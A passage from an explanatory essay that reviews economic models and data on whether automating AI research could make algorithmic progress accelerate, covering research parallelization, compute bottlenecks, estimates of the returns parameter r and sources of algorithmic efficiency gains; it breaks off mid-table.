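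Trammell therefore adds an input he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and organization that let many researchers work at once. An accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at the same time, and software that coordinates a team of AI agents lets one project use more compute. In his model, useful research effort equals the number of researchers or the number who can work productively at once with current tools, whichever is smaller.

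He distinguishes three cases by how fast the tools improve. They are easiest to see with *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, the values behind the earlier example with *r* = 2. Each doubling of AI software then doubles the number of automated researchers. The first three rows of the table show his cases, and the last row adds the case where the tools do not improve at all.

| Rise in the number of researchers who can work usefully, per doubling of AI software | Change in the growth rate | Result |
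|---|---|---|
| 2 times or more | +41% | Progress accelerates as in the ordinary model |
| 1.6 times | +13% | Progress accelerates more slowly |
| 1.41 times | None | Growth is faster than before but steady |
| None | −29% | Growth fades |

An estimate of *r* above 1 is therefore no longer enough to conclude that the loop accelerates, though an *r* below 1 still means that it does not, because better tools only let a laboratory use the researchers it has.

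A laboratory also could not avoid waiting for results by running every possible experiment at once. Trammell calculates that storing all possible versions of a system with 10 trillion parameters would take a structure so large that light would need many times the age of the universe to cross it. The laboratory has to choose which experiments to run, and good choices depend on earlier results. Some calculations within a training run must also wait for earlier ones. Extra chips allow more training runs side by side, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each run.

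Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy starts with everything the others know, and copies can share code and records without years of schooling. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together, but not an unlimited one. Copies also tend to have the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr together. Developers may eventually be able to give AI researchers more varied ways of thinking than any human team has. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he argues that whether and when it does depends partly on a factor almost nobody has measured.

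Cunningham and colleagues report an early measurement from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Paying human contributors remained worthwhile for longer, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. The agents' curve of progress against spending comes from a single run, and it does not show whether they were duplicating work or had exhausted the easy improvements. Trammell proposes testing this by giving ever larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time.

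### Narrow progress and temporary spurts

The loop may also accelerate without changing much outside the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce goods and services. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. A system can try thousands of changes to a training program and immediately measure which ones save time, but it would take longer to learn whether a bakery chain should change its suppliers, because the result may take a year to appear and depend on many other factors.

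Progress in broad capabilities could slow down even as algorithms improve faster. Suppose that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises the growth rate of that efficiency by 20 percent, but also makes a given improvement in algorithms add 20 percent less to broad capabilities. The growth rate of broad capabilities is then multiplied by 1.2 × 0.8, or 0.96, a fall of 4 percent with each doubling. A shortage of data could reduce the contribution of algorithms in this way. Much everyday work lacks the almost unlimited practice with clear results that games, mathematics and programming provide.

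For the economy, this would be partial automation. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. They add that it might not stay narrow, because a system that searches for better algorithms could find one that learns from very few examples or keeps learning while in use. Such an algorithm would help with the work that provides little practice.

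Uneven progress can also stall the loop inside the laboratory. Suppose that training a system takes 100 units of compute, 50 for each of two necessary processes, and that AI can improve only the second. The formula for overall efficiency is

$$\frac{1}{A}=\frac{1}{A_1}+\frac{1}{A_2},$$

where *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub> are the efficiencies of the two processes.

| Improvement in the second process | Compute needed for both | Overall gain in efficiency |
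|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.00 |
| 2 times | 75 | 1.33 |
| 10 times | 55 | 1.82 |
| 100 times | 50.5 | 1.98 |

The first improvements help a great deal, and if they also make AI better at finding more, progress speeds up for a while. It then stalls because nearly all the remaining compute goes to the process that AI can't improve. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A spurt can also end because a component has little room for improvement. If the programs that do calculations on a chip already use half of its capacity, improving them can yield at most a factor of two.

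A brief spurt and the start of a lasting acceleration look the same in a chart of total progress, so it helps to know which components are improving. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished system run faster, and least with the basic design of new systems. If AI starts to help with basic design as well, a stalled loop can resume.

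### Training time and the limits of AI software

Each new system also takes months to train, as Ord pointed out. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that this delays the loop without stopping it. By its central estimate, AI software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Training time must then halve too, so developers need a sixth doubling of efficiency, which they can use to train an equally good system in half the time. The delay is longer if automation arrives suddenly, before developers have shortened their training runs. In a simple simulation, a first run of 100 days makes the acceleration take about three times as long as it would without training, and a first run of 30 days makes it take twice as long. Both results assume that developers can shorten training as efficiency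 improves, and Trammell's sequential steps are one reason they might not be able to.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation and the economy, includes a brake that grows stronger as AI software approaches its upper limit. If AI software starts at 1 and can reach at most *A*<sub>max</sub>, the model multiplies its growth rate by

$$1-\frac{\ln A}{\ln A_{\max}}.$$

If software can improve at most 10,000-fold, a hundredfold improvement covers half the distance to that maximum on a logarithmic scale, and growth is half what it would otherwise be. The maximum is highly speculative. The model allows values from 50 to 100 million, and its documentation gives the default as 10,000 in one place and 100,000 in another. By one rough argument in the documentation, an image classifier could be trained with a ten-billionth of the computation used to train a leading one.

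The choice of maximum matters a great deal. With this brake added to the loop of Chan and colleagues, in which *λ* − *β* is 0.39, progress speeds up to a peak and then slows as software nears the limit. With a maximum of 50, progress is never more than about 10 percent faster than at the start. With 10,000, it peaks at 3.7 times the starting pace, and with 100 million at nearly 70 times. All three loops start with the same *r* and eventually stop.

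Whether an obstacle slows the loop or stops it depends mainly on whether better AI also eases the obstacle.

| Obstacle | Effect if nothing eases it | What could ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that only people can do | Stops the acceleration, at a level that depends on the share of tasks left | Automation that keeps spreading to the remaining tasks |
| Compute for experiments | Stops it if compute and researchers are complements | Smaller, cheaper or better-planned experiments |
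| Research that cannot be divided | Stops it | Better tools for testing and coordination |
| Improvement in only one component | Stops it after a spurt | AI that also improves the other components |
| Narrow capabilities | Does not stop it, but keeps much of the effect out of the wider economy | Discoveries that carry over to other work |
| Training time | Slows it | Shorter training runs |
| Upper limit on AI software efficiency | Slows it, then stops it | A different kind of AI with a higher limit |

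## What economy-wide statistics show

National statistics provide the longest record for judging how much these obstacles matter. But no statistical agency measures instructions, so Growiec and colleagues built their own data series for the United States from 1968 to 2019.

They used O\*NET, a database that describes nearly 1,000 occupations, to split labor into manual and cognitive work. For each occupation, they averaged the scores for manual features, such as dexterity, repetitive motion and operating vehicles, and counted the remainder as cognitive. They then multiplied these shares by the hours worked in each occupation to get national totals. Cognitive work made up 64 percent of labor in 2019, up 6 percentage points since 1968.

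For capital, they classified equipment by who uses it. They counted most of a machine's value as hardware if mostly manual workers use it, and as digital software if mostly office workers do. They treated buildings as pure hardware, and intellectual property, which includes computer programs, as pure digital software. By this method, digital software made up 48 percent of US capital in 2019, up 5 percentage points.

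The model also multiplies both kinds of instructions by the stock of ideas. Nobody can observe that stock, so it is assumed to have grown by a constant 1.5 percent a year.

| Input | Growth per year | Contribution to GDP growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Physical labor | 0.8% | 0.17 |
| Physical capital | 2.8% | 0.64 |
| Human cognitive work | 2.8% | 1.13 |
| Digital software | 4.8% | 0.75 |
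| Unexplained | | 0.02 |
| Total | | 2.71 |

Human thinking contributed the most because it has a weight of about 40 percent in output, compared with about 16 percent for digital software, which grew much faster.

In total, instructions grew by 3.5 percent a year and hardware by 1.8 percent, but 1.5 points of the 3.5 are the assumed growth of ideas. Without them, instructions grew by 2 percent a year, hardly faster than hardware. If the full gap is real, computers have already begun to lift the limit that human thinking set in the industrial era. The tiny unexplained remainder does not confirm the model, because Growiec and colleagues chose its parameters to reproduce average GDP growth.

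Growth did not speed up as computers did more of the cognitive work. Digital software rose by 88 percent relative to all instructions, and it rose fastest after the early 2000s. But software added most to growth in the 1970s and from the 1990s to the mid-2000s, and less after that. Growiec and colleagues speculate that this decline is temporary and that AI will bring a new period of automation. The decline would also make sense if people and programs are complements, because adding more programs, the abundant input, would then raise output less and less.

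### How far digital software could replace human thinking

Growiec and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between human cognitive work and digital software at 0.36, which makes them strong complements. Their formula for total instructions, with each quantity measured relative to its average over the period, is

$$S=\left(0.71\,H^{-1.74}+0.29\,\Psi^{-1.74}\right)^{-1/1.74}.$$

If human cognitive work stays at its average (*H* = 1) while digital software grows without limit, the second term vanishes. Total instructions then approach 0.71<sup>−1/1.74</sup>, or about 1.22, a gain of only about 22 percent. The last column of the table shows the resulting effect on output, using the paper's elasticity of 0.83 between hardware and instructions and keeping hardware fixed.

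| Digital software | Total instructions | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 1.11 |
| Unlimited | 1.22 | 1.12 |

These figures follow from the paper's parameters but are not among its findings, and they extrapolate far beyond its data. Over the 51 years, digital software grew about 11-fold and human cognitive work about fourfold, so the ratio of software to human work rose less than threefold, whereas the figures here involve a millionfold rise. *H* also includes the stock of ideas, so keeping it fixed rules out new ideas, whether people or machines find them.

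The elasticity is uncertain because Growiec and colleagues calibrated it rather than estimating it. They looked for parameters with which the model roughly matches three averages: GDP growth, labor's share of income, and the extra pay for an hour of cognitive work, which is about 10 percent. They also excluded values that made labor's share or the extra pay swing implausibly. With six parameters to choose and only three averages to match, quite different elasticities might fit nearly as well. They give no margin of error, and their chosen values produce extra pay of 17 percent rather than about 10 percent.

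The inputs have problems too. The calculation assumes constant progress of 1.5 percent a year, which rules out any burst or slowdown in new ideas. The O\*NET scores come from a single date, so the calculation also assumes that a secretary in 1968 did the same mix of tasks as one in 2019. All the measured change therefore comes from people moving between occupations. The data also stop in 2019, before today's AI systems existed.

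Growiec and colleagues checked what happens if tasks change within occupations. They used existing data on such changes in West Germany, recorded at four dates, and extended the trends in straight lines.

| | Tasks fixed | Tasks change |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in cognitive share of labor | 6 points | 29 points |
| Rise in digital share of capital | 5 points | 34 points |
| Growth of ideas per year | 1.5% | 0.7% |
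| Contribution of human cognitive work | 1.13 points | 1.14 points |
| Contribution of digital software | 0.75 points | 1.28 points |
| Elasticity between the two | 0.36 | 0.39 |

Digital software now ranks above human thinking, so the ranking in the main result is not reliable. Instructions also grow faster than hardware in this version, at 3.2 percent a year compared with 0.7 percent, even without the growth of ideas. The straight lines probably exaggerate the change, as Growiec and colleagues acknowledge, and the true values may lie between the two columns. The elasticity hardly changes, which is only mildly reassuring because both versions are set to match the same three averages.

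### Whether ideas have become harder to find

The accounts simply assume that ideas arrive at a steady pace. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it takes to keep up such a pace. Their method is a single division:

$$\text{research productivity}=\frac{\text{growth rate of productivity}}{\text{number of researchers}}.$$

Romer's equation implies that this ratio stays constant. For the numerator, Bloom and colleagues used total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital. For the denominator, they divided research spending by the average earnings of college-educated men to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

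By this measure, US research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, since the growth rate fell by less than half.

Computer chips show the same pattern without any slowdown in output. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by 2014 this took 18 times as much research as in 1971. Industry-wide estimates range from 8 to 26 times, depending on how much of each company's spending is counted. The figure for Intel alone, 347, is a poor guide because the company accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in research productivity for crop yields, for treatments of cancer and heart disease, and in more than 85 percent of the individual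 firms they studied. The blog Nintil describes a follow-up by other economists that extended the result beyond the United States.

Research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year for chips, faster than for the whole economy. Yet *β*, the measure of how fast ideas become harder to find, is much lower for chips, because it is the rate of this decline divided by the rate of progress. Chip density grew by 35 percent a year, so *β* for chips is about 0.2 (6.8 divided by 35). The economy's productivity grew by less than 2 percent a year, which gives a *β* of about 3. An economy-wide *β* is therefore a poor guide to any single technology, including AI.

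The spending data also show a weakness in the hardware–software accounts. Bloom and colleagues measured economy-wide research by investment in intellectual property, which they describe as mainly research and development, along with software, music, books and movies. Growiec and colleagues counted all of this category as digital software, so they may have credited computers with much of the work of human researchers.

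Bloom and colleagues define an idea as anything that raises productivity by a fixed percentage. They concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. Their ratio depends on both how well research produces ideas and how well ideas produce growth, so a problem at either step would lower it.

Two later studies separate the steps by counting patents. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, by Growiec and colleagues, also adds research equipment, which Bloom and colleagues do not treat as a separate input. With equipment included, the combined productivity of researchers and equipment shows no lasting fall between 1968 and 2019. It fell until the 1980s, rose until about 2010 and then began to fall again. In this account, researchers need ever better equipment to find ideas and have not had enough of it, but ideas have not become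 harder to find as such. If so, governments could get more ideas by paying for equipment rather than for more staff.

This result depends on how the equation treats equipment. Growiec and colleagues let equipment's productivity follow a wave over time, which fits the data far better than a steady trend but builds the swings into the model. In their other versions, the elasticity of substitution between equipment and staff ranges from 0.74 to 2.5, so even the finding that the two are complements is uncertain.

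Their figures are also consistent with ideas getting harder to find. Patent applications per researcher rose by 1.1 percent a year. But applications per researcher as a percentage of existing patents, which is closer to a growth rate, fell by 1.3 percent a year. Existing patents grew by 2.4 percent a year, so a rough calculation that ignores equipment gives a *β* of about 0.5, which is far below 3 but still above zero.

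*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses much better data, covering the patents of all US firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research fell among publicly listed companies, as earlier studies had found, but rose among all firms, and so did counts of widely cited and breakthrough patents. When a firm raised its research spending by 10 percent, its patents rose by about 2.6 percent at the start of the period and 4.8 percent near the end.

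Patents also did not become less useful to the firms that held them. Firms whose patents grew faster had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. But the growth that patents did not explain declined, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be gaining less from each other's ideas. Changes in regulation or competition could also have slowed growth.

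Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents are an imperfect count of ideas, and the most valuable ideas may never be patented. Their results are also correlations within firms, so they don't establish the effect of research. Still, the data cover enough firms to cast real doubt on the claim that research itself has become less productive. They don't support Romer's account of steady growth, however, because research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat.

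How much automated research would raise growth depends on which step has weakened. If ideas are harder to find, a large enough supply of machine researchers could make up for it. But if ideas now add less to growth because something else limits the economy, more research would produce many more ideas and only a little more output.

### How much past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti test whether weak links, the tasks that machines have not yet taken over, hold the economy back. No record exists of which tasks machines did in each decade since 1950, so they had OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the literature and writes reports, list 100 or more essential tasks for each of several industries and judge how far machines had taken over each one. For US private business as a whole, the estimated automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023.

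They combined these shares with official figures for output, capital and labor. In private business, the productivity of machines at a given task rose at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people. People's own improvement and all other sources of progress together added roughly nothing, though the official figures already allow for more schooling. Jones and Tonetti say that today's college graduate is probably only a little better than one from 1950 at writing an essay or inverting a matrix without a computer.

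In their model, switching from a worker to a machine adds nothing by itself, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. To measure this gain, they calculate how fast total factor productivity would have grown if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. It would have grown by about 0.2 percent a year instead of 1.2, a loss of 87 percent, because the tasks still done by workers would have held output back.

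Computers' share of total income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3 percent, although computing power kept growing enormously. This fall supports the idea of weak links, because when inputs are complements, the abundant one should earn a shrinking share.

The 87 percent figure for lost growth is much less certain. Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. The loss is 57 percent if the elasticity is 0.1, and 134 percent, more than all the growth that occurred, if it is 0.5. The result depends even more on the AI tool's judgments. If automation proceeded at half the tool's estimated pace, machines in private business improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, rather than 3.6. The robustness check gives no figure for lost growth in that case, but the loss can hardly be large.

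The estimates have also changed between drafts. In an earlier version, Jones and Tonetti put the gap between machines and other sources of progress at 5 points or more, while the March 2026 version puts the gap between machines and people at 3 points or more. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave that February, attributes around half of past growth to automation. The direction of the result is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

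Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which automation also speeds up research. They set *β*, the difficulty of finding ideas, to 3, following Bloom and colleagues, and run the model with machines improving at two speeds.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Almost 10% in 2040 |
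| Income if machines can eventually do every task | Grows explosively, but only in the distant future | Infinite before 2060 |

In the slower case, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth stayed at 2 percent. The faster case starts from growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate. In both cases, if some tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls toward the rate at which people improve at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5 percent a year.

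Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) describes a later version of the fast scenario, in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow.

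### Why partial automation cannot settle the case of full automation

Past automation shows that machines can take over a large part of the work, including much of the thinking, without any lasting rise in the growth rate. It has also been slow. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, firms automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, people would still do 1 percent of all tasks about 170 years from now.

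A longer record of the same kind would not show whether the last tasks will be automated. Jones and Tonetti simulate the slower case three times: once with machines eventually doing every task, once with 3 percent of tasks permanently left to people, and once with the human share shrinking forever without reaching zero. The three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. Similarly, the bakery where only people could judge the dough produced as much as its fully automated rival until all the planners had changed jobs.

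The elasticity of 0.36 has the same limitation. Growiec and colleagues treated people and programs as complements because computers could not do many tasks between 1968 and 2019, and their figure reflects the mix of tasks that computers could and could not do in those years. If computers learn the remaining tasks, the elasticity changes and the 22 percent ceiling no longer holds. With the same weights and an elasticity of 2, a thousandfold increase in digital software would multiply total instructions by nearly 100.

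None of this makes full automation more likely. It would be absent from the historical record whether it is impossible or possible but yet to happen. National statistics would show the difference only after machines had taken over nearly all other work, so earlier evidence has to come from individual tasks, beginning with AI research.

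## What data on AI research say about the strength of the loop

The loop would have to start in AI research. Analysts know roughly how much less compute it takes each year to reach a given level of capability and how fast laboratories have added staff and computers. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an estimate of *r*, which must exceed 1 for a fully automated loop to accelerate.

### Dividing progress by effort

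As in Jones's result for human researchers, ideas that grow at a steady rate grow *r* times as fast as research effort, so

$$r=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}=\frac{g_A}{g_R},$$

where *g<sub>A</sub>* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and *g<sub>R</sub>* that of research inputs, both counted in doublings.

Dividing the growth rate of the stock of ideas by the growth rate of research staff can give a badly wrong estimate of *r* when growth is not steady. Suppose *λ* and *β* are both 1 in a new field, so *r* is 1 and the stock of ideas is proportional to all the research done so far. Researchers have done two years' worth of work at the current pace, and their number grows by 10 percent a year. This year's work adds about 50 percent to the stock, and dividing 50 by 10 gives an *r* of 5. The estimate would come close to the true value of 1 only after some 20 years of the same growth in staff.

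Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found an error of this kind in computer chess. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, publish how many tests they run each day. Between 2013 and 2024, the number of tests grew by 23 percent a year and the program's efficiency by 55 percent. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an *r* of 2.4, which implies that automated chess research would speed up. But when Erdil and colleagues fitted the whole equation to 255 measurements of efficiency, they got 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which implies that it would slow down.

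Another problem is that perfectly steady growth reveals only the ratio of *λ* to *β*, while the speed of an acceleration depends on their difference. In the US productivity data, research and productivity rose so closely together that 66 yearly observations are worth only about three for estimating *λ* and *β* separately. Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out, at the usual significance level, that the measured research had no effect on productivity.

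### Estimates for AI and other software

For most kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate for efficiency, and they measured research effort by counting authors on published papers. They started with possible values of *r* from about 0.03 to 37 and used the data to narrow that range.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of *r* | 90 percent interval |
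|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

A field can progress quickly and still have a low *r* if its research effort also grows quickly. The figures imply that the number of authors nearly doubled every year in computer vision and grew by about 9 percent a year in logic solving. Progress in logic solving was slower but took far less additional effort.

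Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, makes the same comparison across several areas of AI and computer science. It concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts *r* above 1. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill reached central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Two of their three 90 percent intervals extend well below 1, one of them to 0.38, and the third starts at 1.07. Chan and colleagues based their calculation of a tenfold speed-up within 17 months on this work.

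These results agree, but they share a method and similar measures of effort, so they are not independent. Counting authors is a crude measure of effort. If researchers in neighboring fields also contributed, and their number grew more slowly than the number counted, the true *r* is higher than the estimate. The count also leaves out compute, which grew quickly over the same years and may account for much of the progress.

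### How fast AI software improves

The most widely used growth rate for algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study by Ho and others, which found that efficiency roughly triples each year for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues cite two higher estimates for the entire training process, 3.5-fold and 10-fold growth per year. If research inputs also triple each year, these three rates imply *r* values of 1.0, 1.1 and 2.1.

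The tenfold figure is Ho's best guess, from a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. He gives an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold a year, which would put *r* between 0.6 and 3.6, a range that includes nearly every position in the debate.

The range is so wide because few developers publish how much compute they use. One method is to pick a benchmark score and find the models that reached it with less and less compute. This can produce absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold gain per year, because only a handful of models are available for each score. Another method is to fit a statistical model to compute, capability and release date. Ho did this in 2024, assuming all laboratories had equally good software on any given date. Whitfill later argued that without that assumption, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower, and Ho calls the objection potentially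 devastating.

Simpler comparisons suggest a rate of a few times a year. Cunningham and colleagues find that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Ho estimates 2 to 5 times a year by comparing OpenAI's GPT-3 with its much later gpt-oss-20b, which took the same amount of compute to train but does far better on a test of general knowledge. Neither comparison captures all the recent progress in post-training, which teaches a finished language model to reason and carry out tasks. Ho's higher guess is meant to allow for that progress, but too little public data exists to measure it.

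### Gains that appear only with more compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without the main inventions of the past decade to find out which had made AI laboratories more efficient. Most of the inventions cut the compute needed by less than half. Their separate effects multiply to a 22-fold gain, but together they achieved only 7.9-fold because some of the savings overlap. Even with allowances for untested inventions, the total stayed below 100-fold, whereas the 2024 study had estimated 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023.

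Most of the missing gains seem to depend on scale. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced the older LSTM. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much for a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the compute used for leading models in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Estimated gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
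|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 3,360 times |

The first two rows account for 88 percent of the total, measured in doublings. Overall, efficiency grew by a factor of 2.1 a year while inputs tripled, which gives an *r* of only 0.7.

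The apparent rate of progress also depends on the model used as the baseline. Suppose a laboratory trains the same improved Transformer every year and only adds compute at the usual pace. Although its algorithms never change, they seem to become 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. A comparison with an ordinary Transformer shows no improvement.

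In the loop scenario, the laboratory has a fixed amount of compute, so a new design would bring its full advantage at that scale, but the advantage would stop growing. Past estimates of *r* come from a period of rapidly growing compute, so they are probably too high for a loop through AI software alone, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Also, if most of a decade's progress came from two changes, the smooth trend is little help in predicting how soon automated researchers would find a third.

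The evidence for this is only suggestive. The largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 scale extends the LSTM's trend across a roughly 100,000-fold increase in compute, so a small error in the slope would change the result a lot. Developers have also spent years learning how to scale up Transformers, and similar effort might have improved the LSTM's results.

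### Better data as a source of progress

Ho accepts that scale matters but credits better data with most of the gains in efficiency. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, have fairly similar designs. If efficiency had grown tenfold each year, the two would differ by a factor of about a million, which is hard to explain by the changes in design. But developers have also changed how they prepare training data. They used to take text from the web with little processing, and now they filter it, choose the mixture carefully and add large amounts of text written by other models. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

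Training a model to imitate a bigger one can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the bigger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. Gundlach and colleagues left data out of their total because they considered the estimates too uncertain. They cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although the makers of one newer dataset reported a tenfold gain. Their account and Ho's do not entirely conflict, since Ho also counts post-training, where much of the spending on data goes.

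If Ho is right, many estimates of *r* leave a research input out of the denominator, because they count researchers and computers but not money spent on data. If that spending has grown faster than the other inputs, research has been less productive than it seems and *r* is lower. Imitation also has limited value for a laboratory at the frontier, because somebody must first train the bigger model at full cost.

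Automated researchers may be able to produce better data themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering web text gives a one-time boost, but that AI systems could keep designing new post-training exercises. Ho adds that capabilities improved in the year before his essay even though training compute hardly grew. That fits an explanation based on data better than one based on scale, and it is mild evidence that the loop could work with fixed compute.

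### Whether researchers can replace compute

Even a well-measured *r* describes research in which the numbers of people and computers grew together. In the loop, the number of automated researchers would grow while the stock of computers stayed the same. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how the condition for acceleration changes with the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computers.

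| Elasticity between researchers and compute | Condition for the loop to accelerate |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | *r* above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | *r* times labor's share of research above 1 |
| Below 1 | Ideas must become easier to find as the stock grows |

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. With that share, shown in the middle row, *r* has to exceed 3, far above the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. Ho and Whitfill correct their own figures in much the same way. Whitfill and Wu consider the case in the last row fairly implausible, because even a fixed human staff would then make ever faster progress.

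To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from various years between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much a firm raises its research compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is 2.6, which makes them good substitutes by this measure. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, firms increased their use of it more than proportionally. The estimate is high enough for a growing number of researchers to make up for fixed compute.

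The result reverses when the input is the number of experiments near the size of the firm's largest models, instead of raw compute. Compute became cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Firms nevertheless spent a rising share of their budgets on compute, so they probably could not replace it with more researchers. The estimated elasticity is −0.1, which is not statistically different from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the laboratory can also run more experiments.

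The disagreement is therefore about how large an experiment must be to be useful. Raw compute is the right measure if researchers can learn enough from small trials. If useful trials have to grow along with the largest models, the right measure is the number of large experiments. More efficient AI software does not help in this second case, because it makes the experiments and the models they are meant to improve more efficient in the same proportion.

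The data are too weak to show which of these views is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that it could make the near-zero estimate badly wrong. According to a later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio were constant, because the calculation depends on changes within each firm, but both results could be distorted if the true ratio changed over the decade.

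The more optimistic estimate is not very stable either. It drops to 1.5 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and would make compute and researchers mild complements. In the equal-weight formula used earlier, it would cap the speed of progress at about 300 times today's, a much looser limit than an elasticity near zero would give.

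### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the current mix of people, AI systems and computers is already enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Answering this does not require knowing how research would work after full automation. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

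The calculation follows an improvement once around the loop. Suppose algorithms become 1 percent more efficient. Among past models, 1 percent more compute went with a rise of about 0.065 points on the index, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The higher score makes research more productive, by an unknown proportion *e* for each point. The extra research effort then produces *r* times as large a percentage gain in efficiency. For that gain to exceed the original 1 percent,

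$$r\times e\times 6.5>1.$$

They take *r* to be 1 because algorithmic efficiency, staff and computers have all roughly tripled each year. The loop then sustains itself if *e* is above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point.

Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, to see how close laboratories are to a self-sustaining loop. The newer model scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 had found no clear productivity benefit from AI, but in a survey at Anthropic, staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, since 1.09 to the sixteenth power is about 4. They conclude that the loop was not self-sustaining over this period.

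That conclusion depends on algorithmic efficiency tripling each year. The following table, which is not from the paper, recalculates the result for different rates of efficiency growth while keeping research inputs tripling.

| Efficiency growth per year | *r* | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
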